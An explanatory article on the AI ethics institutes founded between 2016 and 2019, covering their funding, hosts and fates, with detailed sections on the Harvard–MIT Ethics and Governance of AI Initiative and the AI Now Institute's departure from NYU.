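# What happened to the AI ethics institutes founded between 2016 and 2019

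## Why AI ethics institutes multiplied between 2016 and 2019

An AI ethics institute is a named centre, board, fund or team that studies or tries to guide the social and moral effects of artificial intelligence (AI). Few existed before 2016. Over the next four years, universities, charitable foundations, technology companies and governments set up dozens of them. By December 2026, some had closed, others had merged into larger bodies, and some of those still operating were doing work quite different from what their founders had announced.

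AI ethics was a young field. *The history of digital ethics* (2025) dates the first conference on the ethics of AI to 2012, and describes earlier specialists in digital ethics as working at marginal institutions or doing it on the side. Within about four years of that conference, the field was getting money and attention from several sources at once.

### What prompted the wave

The earliest institutes predate the scandals that people usually cite to explain them. By December 2015, the Leverhulme Trust, a British research funder, had awarded a grant for a ten-year centre at Cambridge (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015, *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center*). The founders were worried about how fast machine learning, in which programs learn from data, was progressing. In the University of Cambridge's *The future of intelligence*, the centre's deputy director, Zoubin Ghahramani,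 pointed to near-human performance at recognising images and translating languages. Researchers had been organising around long-term concerns about this progress since at least January 2015, when a conference in Puerto Rico led to an open letter on safe and beneficial AI. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) reports that more than 8,000 people signed it.

Machine learning was also being used more outside the laboratory. The *AI Now 2017 Report* (Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues, 2017) attributed a decade of accelerating use to better algorithms and growth in networked computing, among other things. In 2016, these uses began to attract news coverage.

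On 7 May 2016 a Tesla on a Florida highway drove into the side of a lorry that was turning across its path, killing the Tesla's driver. It was the first fatal crash of a car on autopilot. In *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems*, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the probable cause was the lorry driver's failure to yield, together with the car driver's inattention, which came from relying too much on the automation. It also found that the system's design contributed, because it let the driver disengage for long stretches.

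Two weeks later, ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of software used in American courts to estimate how likely a defendant is to offend again. Judges consult these risk scores on matters from bail to release. Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, summarises the finding that the software, COMPAS, wrongly marked Black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate for white defendants. White defendants were more often wrongly rated low risk. Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system* records that the vendor, Northpointe, disputed the analysis but declined to share its own calculations, which it called proprietary. When the AI company DeepMind opened an ethics unit in October 2017, Legassick and Harding (2017), in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, cited the work of Julia Angwin, the investigation's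 lead reporter, as an example of research they admired.

The Brexit vote in June 2016 and the US presidential election that November added a fear that social media was distorting politics. False stories spread widely on social media during both campaigns, and many commentators blamed Facebook for Donald Trump's victory. In 2018 reporters revealed that the voter-profiling firm Cambridge Analytica had harvested millions of Facebook users' data without their permission, and that Google was helping the US Department of Defense to analyse drone footage. Some 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the drone work, Belfield notes, and Google announced that it would not renew the contract. By then the press was calling the public's growing hostility to large technology companies the "techlash".

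Founders cited these events, but it is unclear how much of the wave the events caused. When the Nuffield Foundation, a British charitable trust, launched the Ada Lovelace Institute in March 2018, its trustee Colette Bowe named Cambridge Analytica and that month's first death of a pedestrian in a self-driving car crash. The foundation had already spent six months assembling partners for the institute, so the scandal may have influenced the launch but could hardly have prompted the plan. SiliconANGLE's *Following health data controversy, Google's DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017) tied DeepMind's new unit to criticism of the company's own improper use of health data.

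Green argues that the response to the shock took the form of institutes rather than laws because many people in industry and universities blamed the harms on inattention. They believed that engineers lacked training in ethics and the profession lacked principles, so centres, courses and advisory boards looked like suitable remedies. Companies could also accept these remedies. Alphabet and Microsoft had both told investors that products seen as unethical could damage their reputations and finances.

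The institutes also had a gap to fill. Gershgorn (2017), in *The field of AI research is about to get way bigger*, found almost no academic or corporate research on how AI affects society. Martin Tisné of the philanthropic funder Luminate recalled "a very rapidly moving field that hadn't taken shape at all" in an interview for an evaluation by Etulain, Barry and Horváth (2022). A donor could hope to shape such a field with a few million dollars.

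Governments also had an economic motive. Britain announced its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in the Autumn Budget of 2017. According to the Budget text, reproduced by the Cambridge research centre CSER, the new body was expected to "lay the foundations for AI adoption". The UK government's *Tech sector backs British AI industry with multi million pound investment* (2018) describes the centre's first funding, which came the following April in a package of almost £1 billion to promote the British AI industry. Ministers called the centre the first of its kind in the world. New York University had said much the same of its own institute five months earlier, and the Nuffield Foundation made the claim for Britain in March.

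### Who founded what

Nearly every institute has a host, meaning the university, company, foundation or government department that legally contains it and can close it. Universities hosted most of the well-known ones, but these often had ties to industry. Kate Crawford worked at Microsoft and Meredith Whittaker at Google when they founded the AI Now Institute, according to NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*. Facebook paid for the institute in Munich, and a Facebook director, Quiñonero Candela, announced it as independent in *Facebook and the Technical University of Munich Announce New Independent TUM Institute* (2019). The advisory council of Stanford's institute included Google's Eric Schmidt, Microsoft's Eric Horvitz and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, according to SiliconANGLE's *Stanford launches ambitious new AI institute co-led by former Google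 exec* (2019).

Hoffman was also one of the two largest donors to a joint venture of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which MIT News' *MIT Media Lab to participate in $27 million initiative on AI ethics* announced in January 2017. *As Concern Grows, Another Philanthropy-Backed AI Watchdog Launches*, an overview of the field from the same month, noted that many of the watchdogs' funders came from the technology industry. The money for Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI came from finance, through a donation by the Blackstone co-founder Stephen Schwarzman that Times Higher Education's *Oxford receives £150 million gift to study humanities and AI* (2019) describes as the university's largest since the Renaissance. The University of Oxford's *Inaugural academic team appointed to Oxford University's Institute for Ethics in AI* places the institute inside the Philosophy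 Faculty.

Companies also set up their own ethics teams and boards. Green lists them at Microsoft, Google, Facebook, DeepMind and Axon, which makes police equipment. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019) reports that one of Google's, a committee of outside experts, ended soon after it was announced.

Two bodies are hard to classify by host. The Partnership on AI is a non-profit with no parent, but it belongs with the company foundations because Amazon, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft created it and pledged its first money. Suleyman (2016) explained its creation in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, and Xconomy's *Tech Giants' Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI* reported that the companies pledged an undisclosed sum. Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI is at least half an alignment organisation, meaning one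 that works to make advanced AI systems act as people intend, or to check whether they do.

In the table, a dash means that the source gives no sum. Months up to 2017 mostly follow Belfield.

| Type of host | Date | Institute and host | First funding | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | August 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $5.5 million from the Open Philanthropy Project, plus smaller backers | *As Concern Grows* |
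| University | October 2016 | Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Cambridge | £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust | University of Cambridge |
| University | Late 2016 | K&L Gates Endowment for Ethics and Computational Technologies, Carnegie Mellon | $10 million from the law firm K&L Gates | *As Concern Grows* |
| University | January 2017 | Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, Harvard and MIT | $27 million from five donors | MIT News |
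| University | 2017 | Princeton Dialogues on AI and Ethics, Princeton | – | Green |
| University | November 2017 | AI Now Institute, New York University | – | NYU Tandon |
| University | January 2019 | Institute for Ethics in AI, Technical University of Munich | $7.5 million over five years from Facebook | Quiñonero Candela |
| University | March 2019 | Institute for Human-Centered AI, Stanford | Reported target of over $1 billion | SiliconANGLE |
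| University | June 2019 | Institute for Ethics in AI, Oxford | Part of a £150 million gift | Times Higher Education |
| Foundation | March 2018 | Ada Lovelace Institute, Nuffield Foundation | £5 million over five years | Nuffield Foundation |
| Company | September 2016 | Partnership on AI, six technology companies | Undisclosed, for several years | Xconomy |
| Company | October 2017 | DeepMind Ethics & Society, DeepMind | –, with eight staff | SiliconANGLE |
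| Company | 2019 | Outside ethics committee, Google | – | *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* |
| Government | November 2017 | Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, UK government | £9 million, in April 2018 | UK government |

These sums are not directly comparable. Facebook and Nuffield committed theirs over five years and Leverhulme over ten, while Stanford's was the amount it hoped to raise. Schwarzman's gift paid for a whole humanities centre, which includes the ethics institute.

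### What counts as survival

An institute survives in name if its title still exists, in function if someone still does its work, and in staff if the same people still do that work together. It can survive in one of these ways but not another. For example, the workshop series Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning, which began in 2014, became an annual conference of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society. Its function is stronger than before, although the old title is gone.

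Most of the institutes closed, were absorbed, were redirected or continued. An institute closed if it ended and nobody took over its work, as happened to Google's committee after an outcry over one member's views. It was absorbed if it ended as a separate body but its work or staff moved into a larger one, roughly as those workshops did. It was redirected if it kept its legal existence but was given a different job. In September 2021, for example, ministers changed the role of Britain's data ethics centre and the make-up of its board, telling Parliament that responsible innovation needed "more active support" (UK Parliament, 2021). An institute continued if it still does roughly what its founders set it up to do, even if it has moved, as the research project DigiChina did from the New America think tank to Stanford.

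Redirection is easy to confuse with mission drift, in which an institute changes what it works on to suit its funder or host rather than its stated purpose. An institute founded to study discrimination would have drifted if it took up advertising efficiency because its sponsor sold advertising, but not if its own researchers had moved on to a more pressing harm. Telling the two apart requires evidence about motives, which institutes seldom publish.

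### Money and influence

Core funding gives an institute more freedom than project funding because the institute can spend it on anything. The Harvard and MIT initiative's annual grants to its two lead centres, which averaged about $2.8 million each and supported a range of in-house work, were close to core funding. Its awards of roughly $100,000 for experiments with AI and the news were project funding.

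An endowment is money that the owner keeps and invests so that the yearly return pays for an institute indefinitely. Carnegie Mellon's $10 million, at a return of 4 per cent, would yield $400,000 a year. A spend-down fund gives away all its money before closing. The Harvard and MIT initiative worked much like one, awarding about $23 million to 39 grantees between 2017 and 2022. The Miami Foundation, in Florida, managed the initiative's finances as its fiscal sponsor, a charity that holds money and legal status for a project without a charity of its own.

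One of the two terms that critics of the institutes mostly use is ethics washing, the use of ethics bodies or principles to look responsible and hold off binding rules. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) describes it as turning ethics into a "reputational asset" while companies still base the real decisions on product plans and release dates. Green gives the example of a stalled effort at Twitter to reduce harassment, after which an outside researcher concluded that the company cared more about deflecting criticism than about solving the problem.

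An institute is captured when those it should scrutinise shape its questions or findings. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that a 2024 article on AI policy had seventeen authors, five of whom had industry affiliations that the article did not disclose. One of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research. Undisclosed ties are a warning sign of capture, but they do not prove that anyone changed a conclusion. An institute can take company money without being captured, and one that takes none can still depend on companies for data, access or its staff's next jobs.

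### The institutes that left little record

The fourteen bodies in the table are well documented, which makes them easy to follow but unrepresentative. Most had a launch announcement and a named backer, and several later attracted reporters, evaluators or parliamentary questions. Wood, writing for the education news site EdScoop, mentions a different sort of centre, such as a laboratory at Notre Dame in partnership with IBM, a policy and ethics centre at Syracuse and an AI lab in the University of Rhode Island's library. The trade press briefly reports launches like these, but if the professor in charge leaves and the money runs out, the centre may close without an announcement and leave behind a web page that is no longer updated.

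Even a funder that looks for evidence of its grants' effects may find little. Etulain and colleagues evaluated the Harvard and MIT initiative using more than 200 documents, a survey of grantees and 30 interviews, but seven of the 39 grantees had reported nothing about their effects beyond a list of outputs. Those seven had received 6 per cent of the money, under $200,000 each on average.

Quiet endings like these make the whole group look more durable than it was. Company bodies may look less durable than they were, because a public row gets more coverage than an ethics team that works for years without incident. The share of closures among the fourteen is therefore a poor estimate of the share among the dozens. The table also covers only the United States, Britain and Germany, although governments in Japan, Mexico and Dubai had published their own AI principles by 2021.

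## The Harvard and MIT ethics fund, 2017 to 2022

The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, a joint venture of Harvard and MIT, is better documented than most bodies of its kind because an outside firm evaluated it as it was closing. It was a fund with no institute of its own, anchored at the MIT Media Lab, which builds and tests experimental technology, and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, which works more on law and policy. "Instead of setting up an institution, we've decided to create a dynamic network," Joichi Ito, who directed the Media Lab, said at the launch (reprinted in I-Connect007's *MIT Media Lab to Participate in $27M Initiative on AI Ethics*).

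The launch announcement, Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017), put the fund at $27 million. Reid Hoffman and Omidyar Network, the philanthropic firm of the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, each pledged $10 million. The Knight Foundation, which supports journalism, pledged $5 million, and the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta pledged $1 million each. In their 2022 evaluation, Etulain, Barry and Horváth count $26 million, leaving out Pallotta's $1 million, and credit Omidyar's share to Luminate, a funder that the Omidyar Group founded. Berkman Klein Center's *The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund Commits $7.6 Million* still listed Pallotta as a donor in the summer of 2017, but the Initiative's own list of funders in March 2019 did not. It is unclear what became of his pledge.

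### How the money moved

The Miami Foundation, the Initiative's fiscal sponsor, had already managed funds for Knight. Knight Foundation's *AI Fund FAQ* names eight principals who were to lead the fund. Three were donors or heads of donor organisations, and four came from the two anchor centres. The eighth, Danielle Citron, a law professor at the University of Maryland, belonged to neither group. The donors and anchor centres were also to form the board that awarded the money, so the centres that stood to receive most of it had a say in how it was distributed.

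The first awards, made in July 2017, totalled $7.6 million. The anchor institutions received $5.9 million for work on online information, criminal justice and self-driving cars. Seven smaller organisations shared the rest, and MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance AI Fund funnels $7.6M* describes their plans. Three would hold conferences and workshops. Others would study how to make AI systems' decisions interpretable, or write guidance for companies facing new European data rules. Knight's John Bracken said results from every grant were due within twelve months.

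When a steering committee took over in October 2017, the Initiative had already committed about a third of all the money it would give away. The committee had 18 members, six of whom could vote, and it hired Tim Hwang as the Initiative's first director. *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (The Intercept, 2019) reports that he had been Google's "global public policy lead" for AI. Etulain and colleagues report that the selection process was meant to reflect a "Silicon Valley mindset", which in practice meant deciding quickly, as opportunities came up, with little formal procedure. According to their figures, there were three routes to a grant.

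| Route | How recipients were found | Awards | Sum | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual grants | Reserved for the two anchors | 5 | $14.48 million | 62% |
| Network grants | Contacts of the director and the anchors | 29 | $8.09 million | 35% |
| Challenge grants | Open call on AI and the news | 7 | $0.75 million | 3% |

Berkman Klein received $8.3 million over three years and the Media Lab received $6.2 million over two. Five other Harvard units won network grants worth $1.3 million in total. Including those grants, Harvard and MIT received about 68 per cent of the money.

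The largest network grants went to the new investigative newsroom The Markup ($750,000), Harvard's Shorenstein Center ($700,000) and the AI Now Institute ($662,000). Hwang and the University of Texas at Austin also received funding for COGSEC, a 2021 online conference on media manipulation.

Anyone outside these circles could compete only for the last 3 per cent. Knight had said at the outset that it planned no open call, but one came in September 2018 and drew more than 500 applications, half of them from outside the United States. The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative's *Announcing the Winners of the AI and the News Open Challenge* lists seven winners, including Chequeado, a fact-checking organisation in Argentina, and Tattle, which was building tools to check rumours on WhatsApp in India. Etulain and colleagues counted only six of the 39 grantees as working outside the United States,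 and thought the Initiative could have done more to spread its money.

The fast, informal approach let the Initiative back The Markup before the newsroom had published anything. But choosing grantees through personal contacts will mostly turn up people similar to those contacts, and 80 per cent of the money went to academic institutions.

### The Epstein donations

In the summer of 2019, the public learned that the Media Lab had taken money from Jeffrey Epstein, a financier who had been convicted of a sex offence in 2008 and was by then facing charges of trafficking underage girls. Ito apologised in August. He resigned as director of the lab on 7 September, after The New Yorker reported that he had taken steps to hide the source of the donations.

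In August 2019, MIT put Epstein's gifts at about $800,000. The next month, Axios' *MIT Media Lab director resigns over financial ties to Jeffrey Epstein* (2019) greatly overstated them at more than $8 million. A law firm that reviewed the gifts for MIT found ten, worth $850,000 in total, including $525,000 to the Media Lab between 2013 and 2017. The press figure probably includes two donations that Epstein claimed to have arranged, $2 million from Bill Gates and $5 million from the financier Leon Black. The reviewers found no evidence that this was Epstein's money. They also found that three MIT vice presidents had known of Epstein's conviction since 2013 and had allowed the gifts on condition that they stayed small and unpublicised, according to MIT News' *MIT releases results of fact-finding on engagements with Jeffrey Epstein*. MIT had no policy on controversial donors at the time.

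The Initiative's donors were public from its first day, and Epstein was not one of them. Its connection to him was through Ito and Hoffman. Ito was one of the fund's principals and headed a centre that received $6.2 million from it. Ito also sat on the board of Knight, one of the donors, and left that seat and several others in 2019. Fortune (2025) reports that Hoffman, a main donor, had met Epstein through Ito and the lab's fundraising. Hoffman said in 2019 that their last contact was in 2015, but corrected this in February 2026. Business Today (2026) reports that Hoffman's calendar showed at least six later meetings. At least five were between April and July 2016, the year the Initiative was taking shape, and the last was in March 2018, when it was making grants. Hoffman says that all the contact concerned fundraising for the Media Lab.

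There is little sign that the scandal damaged the fund. It probably does not explain why the Media Lab's annual grants stopped a year before Berkman Klein's, since the lab's last grant was for 2018 and the scandal broke well into 2019. Every award with a known date was made between 2017 and 2019, so the Initiative had probably committed most of its money by the time Ito left. The money was also held in Miami, where MIT's troubles could not easily affect it. Projects continued to report results until 2022.

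The damage to the Initiative's reputation is harder to judge. Rodrigo Ochigame, a graduate student who left Ito's group that August, alleged in The Intercept that promoting "ethical AI" had served technology companies' efforts to avoid binding restrictions. Etulain and colleagues could have examined whether the grantees lost trust or partners because of the affair. They interviewed Ito in January 2022, but the main text of their evaluation never mentions Epstein.

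### What the evaluators found

Caribou Digital, a research consultancy, began the evaluation in August 2021. Its client was the Miami Foundation, which Caribou's *Evaluation of the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Initiative* describes as one of the Initiative's funders. When the Initiative began, nobody had written down how the grants were supposed to produce their effects, so the evaluators had to reconstruct this "theory of change" in hindsight and then measure the grants against it.

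Most of their evidence came from people who had received the money. The Miami Foundation supplied the documents, which included the grantees' proposals and reports. Of the 30 interviews, 25 were with grantees, three with the anchors and two with outsiders. The survey added little, since only eight of the 37 grantees who received it replied.

On this evidence, 14 of the 39 grantees had helped to inform policymakers or companies. This broad category included testimony to Congress by the DigiChina project, which translates and analyses Chinese technology policy, and a 2018 dinner at which people from the two anchors gave Mark Zuckerberg their views on content moderation.

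Ten grantees linked their work to a change in policy or practice, though the strength of these claims varies a good deal. The Oxford Internet Institute's claim is the best supported because Amazon, which made the change, published an article crediting the institute's researchers. Amazon had built a test from their paper on algorithmic fairness and European discrimination law into a product that checks AI systems for bias.

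In Massachusetts, the anchors wrote to legislators who were considering whether to require risk-assessment software in pretrial detention decisions, urging them to study the pros and cons more fully. The legislators amended the bill along those lines. The letter may have influenced them, but this account comes from the anchors' reports and from Ito. The state's branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used part of its $500,000 to hire a policy lawyer for a campaign against government use of face recognition. Etulain and colleagues say the campaign contributed to eight local bans, although the ACLU mentioned seven in its survey response. The ACLU was an established campaigning organisation and might have won some of those bans without the grant.

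Other claims have little evidence behind them. The Media Lab built Gobo, a tool that lets people adjust the algorithms behind their social media feeds. When Facebook published a post explaining to users why they see what they see, the Gobo team took this as a sign that Facebook was paying attention to their questions. Facebook may have been, but many other critics were asking the same thing.

Self-reporting can also lead to an undercount. Several grantees told the evaluators that technology companies rarely say what has influenced them, and that confidentiality agreements hid some successes. Meedan, which makes fact-checking software, said that some of its partners had changed their policies because of its work and that this was underreported. Listing only outputs, as seven grantees did, does not always mean that a project failed. One award, $20,000 for a conference called WeRobot, did not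 require a report.

Citation counts provide a check on grantees' accounts of their own work. The evaluators looked at a random sample of 45 academic works from the more than 250 publications they had traced. Citations ranged from none to 985. About a third of the works had 100 or more, and nearly another third had five or fewer. Some may have had few citations only because they were recent. The University of Regina in Canada, which received $275,000, said that its dozen or so papers on misinformation had well over 2,000 citations. Its lead researcher, Gordon Pennycook, attributed this largely to timing, since the group had started studying false news just as others were becoming interested in it.

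The fund was least successful at building the "dynamic network" Ito had promised. Grantees sometimes met at one another's events, but the evaluators found no official effort to bring the projects together and no lasting collaboration between the Media Lab and Berkman Klein. Interviewees disagreed about whether a community existed. Some said it did and that the anchors had helped build it, while others saw a healthy field in which computer science and social science had remained largely separate.

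The field grew so fast that within a year of receiving their grant, the organisers of the fairness workshops found it practically impossible to keep their planned annotated bibliography up to date. The Initiative contributed to that growth, but so did universities, companies and other foundations, and the evaluation had no comparison group to separate their effects.

### What outlived the fund

The Initiative closed because its funding ended, so its closure is weak evidence of whether it succeeded. The outcomes of the projects it paid for are a fairer test. The table shows their status in spring 2022, when the evaluators finished.

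| Project | Grant | Position in spring 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| The Markup | $750,000 | Independent newsroom with hundreds of published articles |
| CivilServant, research on online harassment | $275,000 | Part of Cornell University, as the Citizens and Technology Lab |
| DigiChina | $250,000 | Programme at Stanford, with several years of money from the Ford Foundation |
| Data Nutrition Project, quality labels for datasets | $230,000 | Running with a part-time team |
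| Fairness workshops | $166,714 | Stand-alone annual conference, known as FAccT |
| Digital Asia Hub, research network in Hong Kong | $100,000 | Active |
| Tattle | $100,000 | Organisation whose founders had left their jobs to run it |
| Assembly, fellowships for engineers and policy staff | Mostly within the anchors' grants | Part of the new Institute for Rebooting Social Media |
| University courses at the anchors | Within the anchors' grants | Apparently no longer offered |

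Several of the survivors had found another home or another source of money. The Markup is the clearest case. Its founders, including Julia Angwin, who had led ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, had raised $25 million by the end of the grant period in April 2019. The Initiative's $750,000 was about 3 per cent of that. A newsroom that could raise so much before publishing might well have started without the Initiative, although seed money can matter more than its size suggests because it pays the first staff and reassures later donors.

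The grant is a more plausible cause of the fairness workshops' growth. The workshops had been a small annual event attached to the main machine learning conferences, and their organisers say the Initiative's money let them start a separate conference. One organiser, Solon Barocas of Cornell, described researchers from different disciplines meeting there and returning the next year with a joint paper. The Intercept lists Google, Facebook and Microsoft among the conference's other sponsors.

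Teaching proved less durable. The anchors had offered a joint course on the ethics and governance of AI, and seminars on compliance and on AI and the law. By 2022 the evaluators could find no sign that any of these was still running. Cambridge and York had started master's degrees in related subjects and dozens of online courses were available, so there was still demand. The evaluators also found references to 21 AI products that grantees had built or improved, but often could not tell whether they were still in use. MuckRock, whose software helps journalists with public records, was an exception. It had 70,000 registered users, but it was already an established platform before the grant.

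The projects that were still running in 2022 may not have lasted until 2026. Some had been without the Initiative's money for only a year or two when the evaluators looked, and small organisations often run into trouble when their second or third grant ends. MIT Media Lab's *AI Ethics and Governance* says that some of MIT's work is continuing at the university's Dalai Lama Center for Ethics and Transformative Values. The Initiative's name survives mainly on its website, which still describes it as "supporting work in three domains", though the newest announcement there is of the challenge grants from March 2019.

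## The AI Now Institute leaves its university

The AI Now Institute, one of the Harvard and MIT fund's grantees, grew out of a public symposium that the White House and New York University's Information Law Institute organised in New York on 7 July 2016. Kate Crawford of Microsoft and Meredith Whittaker of Google chaired the symposium, and it covered social inequality, health, labour and ethics. According to NYU Law's *NYU’s Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium* (2016), Crawford told the audience that the underlying questions were who would benefit from AI systems, "who gets to decide how these systems work" and who would face the risks.

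A second symposium followed in July 2017 at the MIT Media Lab. Microsoft's *AINow Symposium Recap* (2017) describes an invitation-only workshop where each guest had to consider which issue the field most needed to address within a year. By then the organisers were planning a permanent centre, which they launched at New York University (NYU) on 15 November.

Six NYU schools supported the new institute, and its founders joined the engineering faculty. NYU Tandon reported that the advisory board included a justice of the California Supreme Court and the president of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights law organisation. Partnership on AI's *AI Now Institute* lists the institute's early subjects as rights and liberties, labour and automation, bias and inclusion, and safety and critical infrastructure.

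### Who paid in the early years

Most of the early money that can be traced came from foundations. Ford Foundation's *For the AI Now Institute to establish a Civil Rights Program Associate* records a $250,000 grant to NYU in October 2017, and Ford gave the same amount again in August 2019. The profile *AI Now Institute* on InfluenceWatch, a website run by the conservative Capital Research Center, also lists the MacArthur, Alfred P. Sloan, Robert Wood Johnson and Minderoo foundations, among others. It takes these names from the institute's own list of past supporters.

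The same list includes two company research groups, Microsoft Research and DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company. The sums do not seem to be public, so it is unclear how much of the budget came from companies. The founders' jobs tied the institute to industry more closely than a donation would have, since both founders worked for companies it was likely to study. In its *AI Now 2018 Report* (2018), the institute still named industry among the groups it worked with.

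The founders were willing to criticise their employers despite these ties. In 2018 Whittaker helped organise a mass walkout of Google employees over the company's handling of sexual misconduct.

Today the AI Now Institute takes no money from corporate donors, on the grounds that its work examines technology companies. It announces this rule in the same sentence as its independence "as of mid-2022", so it is unclear whether the rule began then or earlier. Leaving the university would have been a convenient time to adopt it, because the institute had to rearrange its funding anyway.

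The rule excludes companies but not fortunes made in them. In June 2024, the institute's supporters included Omidyar Network and Luminate, whose money comes from the founder of eBay.

### Algorithmic impact assessment

The institute's best-known early proposal was the algorithmic impact assessment, in which a public agency works out how an automated system is likely to affect people and publishes the results before it starts using the system. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz, Crawford and Whittaker, 2018) sets out the stages.

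The agency reviews a system before acquiring it. It then tells the public which automated systems it uses or plans to use, and publishes its own assessment of them. People then have a period to comment, and another to challenge the agency if they think it has fallen short. The agency later repeats the whole assessment, since a system and its uses can change.

Reisman and colleagues compared this to an environmental impact assessment, in which a developer must study the likely damage before building. They also discussed trade secrecy, which reporters had run into with COMPAS. In a passage that StatsChat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2018) reproduces, they wrote that assessments "will not solve all of the problems" of automated decisions but would inform the public and start a useful conversation.

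Canada's federal government made a version of the idea compulsory with its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2019. Departments must complete an algorithmic impact assessment before they use a system to make or support decisions about people. Officials answer a questionnaire about the system, its data and the decisions it affects, and the score places the system at one of four impact levels. Higher levels have stricter requirements, such as outside review, and at the top two levels a human must make the final decision. Departments must publish the results of the assessment.

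The Canadian version lacks an important part of the 2018 proposal, a period in which the public can comment on a system or challenge it before use. Officials mostly assess their own department's plans. It is hard to say how much credit AI Now deserves for the rule. The name and basic idea match, but Canadian officials were developing their own approach at about the same time.

### From New York University to the Federal Trade Commission

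In November 2021 three of the institute's senior people joined the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. Its chair, Lina Khan, had become known for criticizing large technology companies' market power. Whittaker, then the institute's faculty director, became Khan's senior adviser on AI. Amba Kak, its director of global policy, and Sarah Myers West, a research scholar, also became senior advisers. The FTC described their team as "an informal AI Strategy Group" that would advise on emerging technology. The trade publication Capacity treated Whittaker's appointment as a further sign that the Biden administration meant to take on large technology companies (*Google faces dual Washington challenge as activist joins FTC*, 2021).

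The group later disbanded, and it is difficult to trace any particular FTC decision to it, but its effect on the institute is clearer. Kak finished her term in 2022, according to the AI Now Institute, and returned that September as co-executive director alongside Myers West. Whittaker became president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal and kept only an advisory role at AI Now. By June 2024, Crawford was no longer active there.

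InfluenceWatch lists Myers West as co-director from August 2018, but that cannot be right if she was a research scholar in 2021. More likely, she joined the institute then. Both successors had worked there under its founders, so the handover kept some of the original staff together even though the institute left its university.

### Three legal forms

At different times, AI Now has been either an independent charity or a project of Aspiration, a San Francisco non-profit that acts as a fiscal sponsor for technology projects. Sources describe it both ways. The Ford Foundation's grant records and the MacArthur Foundation's *Aspiration* show who received the money.

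| Funder | Approved | Paid to | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford Foundation | October 2017 | New York University | $250,000 | A post guiding research on AI and civil rights |
| Ford Foundation | August 2019 | New York University | $250,000 | Research on AI's impact on rights and liberties |
| Ford Foundation | April 2022 | Aspiration | $170,000 | Research on the ethical use and regulation of AI |
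| Ford Foundation | March 2023, increased February 2024 | Aspiration | $575,000 | Research on concentrated power in the technology industry |
| Ford Foundation | February 2025 | Aspiration | $0 | The same |
| MacArthur Foundation | 2025 | Aspiration | $300,000 | Flexible support as work on national security and geopolitics grows |
| Ford Foundation | November 2025 | AI Now Institute Inc | $367,500 | Research on concentrated power in the technology industry |

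NYU was AI Now's legal host until about 2022. Aspiration then took over the administration, which it says includes payroll, contracts and grants for its projects. The independence AI Now announced in mid-2022 was therefore only from NYU, since it did not yet have a charity of its own.

The AI Now Institute's new corporation gained charitable status in June 2025, according to Holdings' *Ai Now Institute Inc*, a profile that reproduces federal tax data. In late 2025 the institute still described itself as a project of Aspiration, although the Ford Foundation was already paying the new corporation directly. A year later, the institute described itself as a 501(c)(3), the tax category for American charities. Ford's entry for $0 probably means that it redirected a planned grant to the new corporation, although Ford gives no reason for the entry.

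### From social effects to concentrated power

Ford's grants also show when the institute's purpose changed. In April 2022, Ford was still funding research on the "ethical use and regulation" of AI, but by March 2023 it was funding work on the harm done by "unaccountable and concentrated power within the tech industry".

The institute's *2023 Landscape* report, published that April, made the new purpose explicit. According to InfluenceWatch, its proposals included restricting how much data companies can gather, enforcing competition law against the largest firms and requiring companies to "affirmatively demonstrate that they are not doing harm". The report also called for controls stronger than audits. In 2018 the institute had asked public agencies to assess the systems they bought, but now it wanted governments to limit what the companies selling those systems could do.

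The change looks more like the institute's own choice than mission drift. At the first symposium, Crawford had asked who gets to decide about AI systems, and at the 2017 launch she said the turn to AI was "deeply connected to power". Power was therefore a theme from the start, though one among several. By the time it published the new programme, the institute had also left its host and given up company money, which an organisation trying to please its funders would be unlikely to do.

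Working for months at the FTC, a competition regulator, probably pushed the institute's leaders in the same direction. Whittaker already had such interests, since the FTC introduced her as a scholar of AI's political economy and the companies that profit from it.

The foundations' influence is harder to rule out. Some of them had their own reasons for wanting to curb large companies, and Ford's wording changed at about the same time as AI Now's. But the descriptions of Ford's later grants include "diagnosing" harms and offering "actionable" recommendations. AI Now constantly uses both words about itself, so Ford may well have taken the wording from the institute's applications.

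AI Now Institute's *Research Archives* list a paper on the safety of military AI from June 2024, before MacArthur's awards of 2025 and 2026, both of which mention national security. This timing suggests that the foundation was backing work already under way, rather than that the institute took up the subject for the money. It doesn't rule out MacArthur's influence altogether, because the foundation had also supported the institute in earlier years.

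The institute presents its history as more continuous than it was. AI Now Institute's *Our Research Areas* places reports on disability and bias (2019) and on algorithms in the public sector (2021) under the heading "confronting tech power". Those reports came from the earlier programme on AI's social effects, before the institute used that label.

### Its work, staff and money in 2025 and 2026

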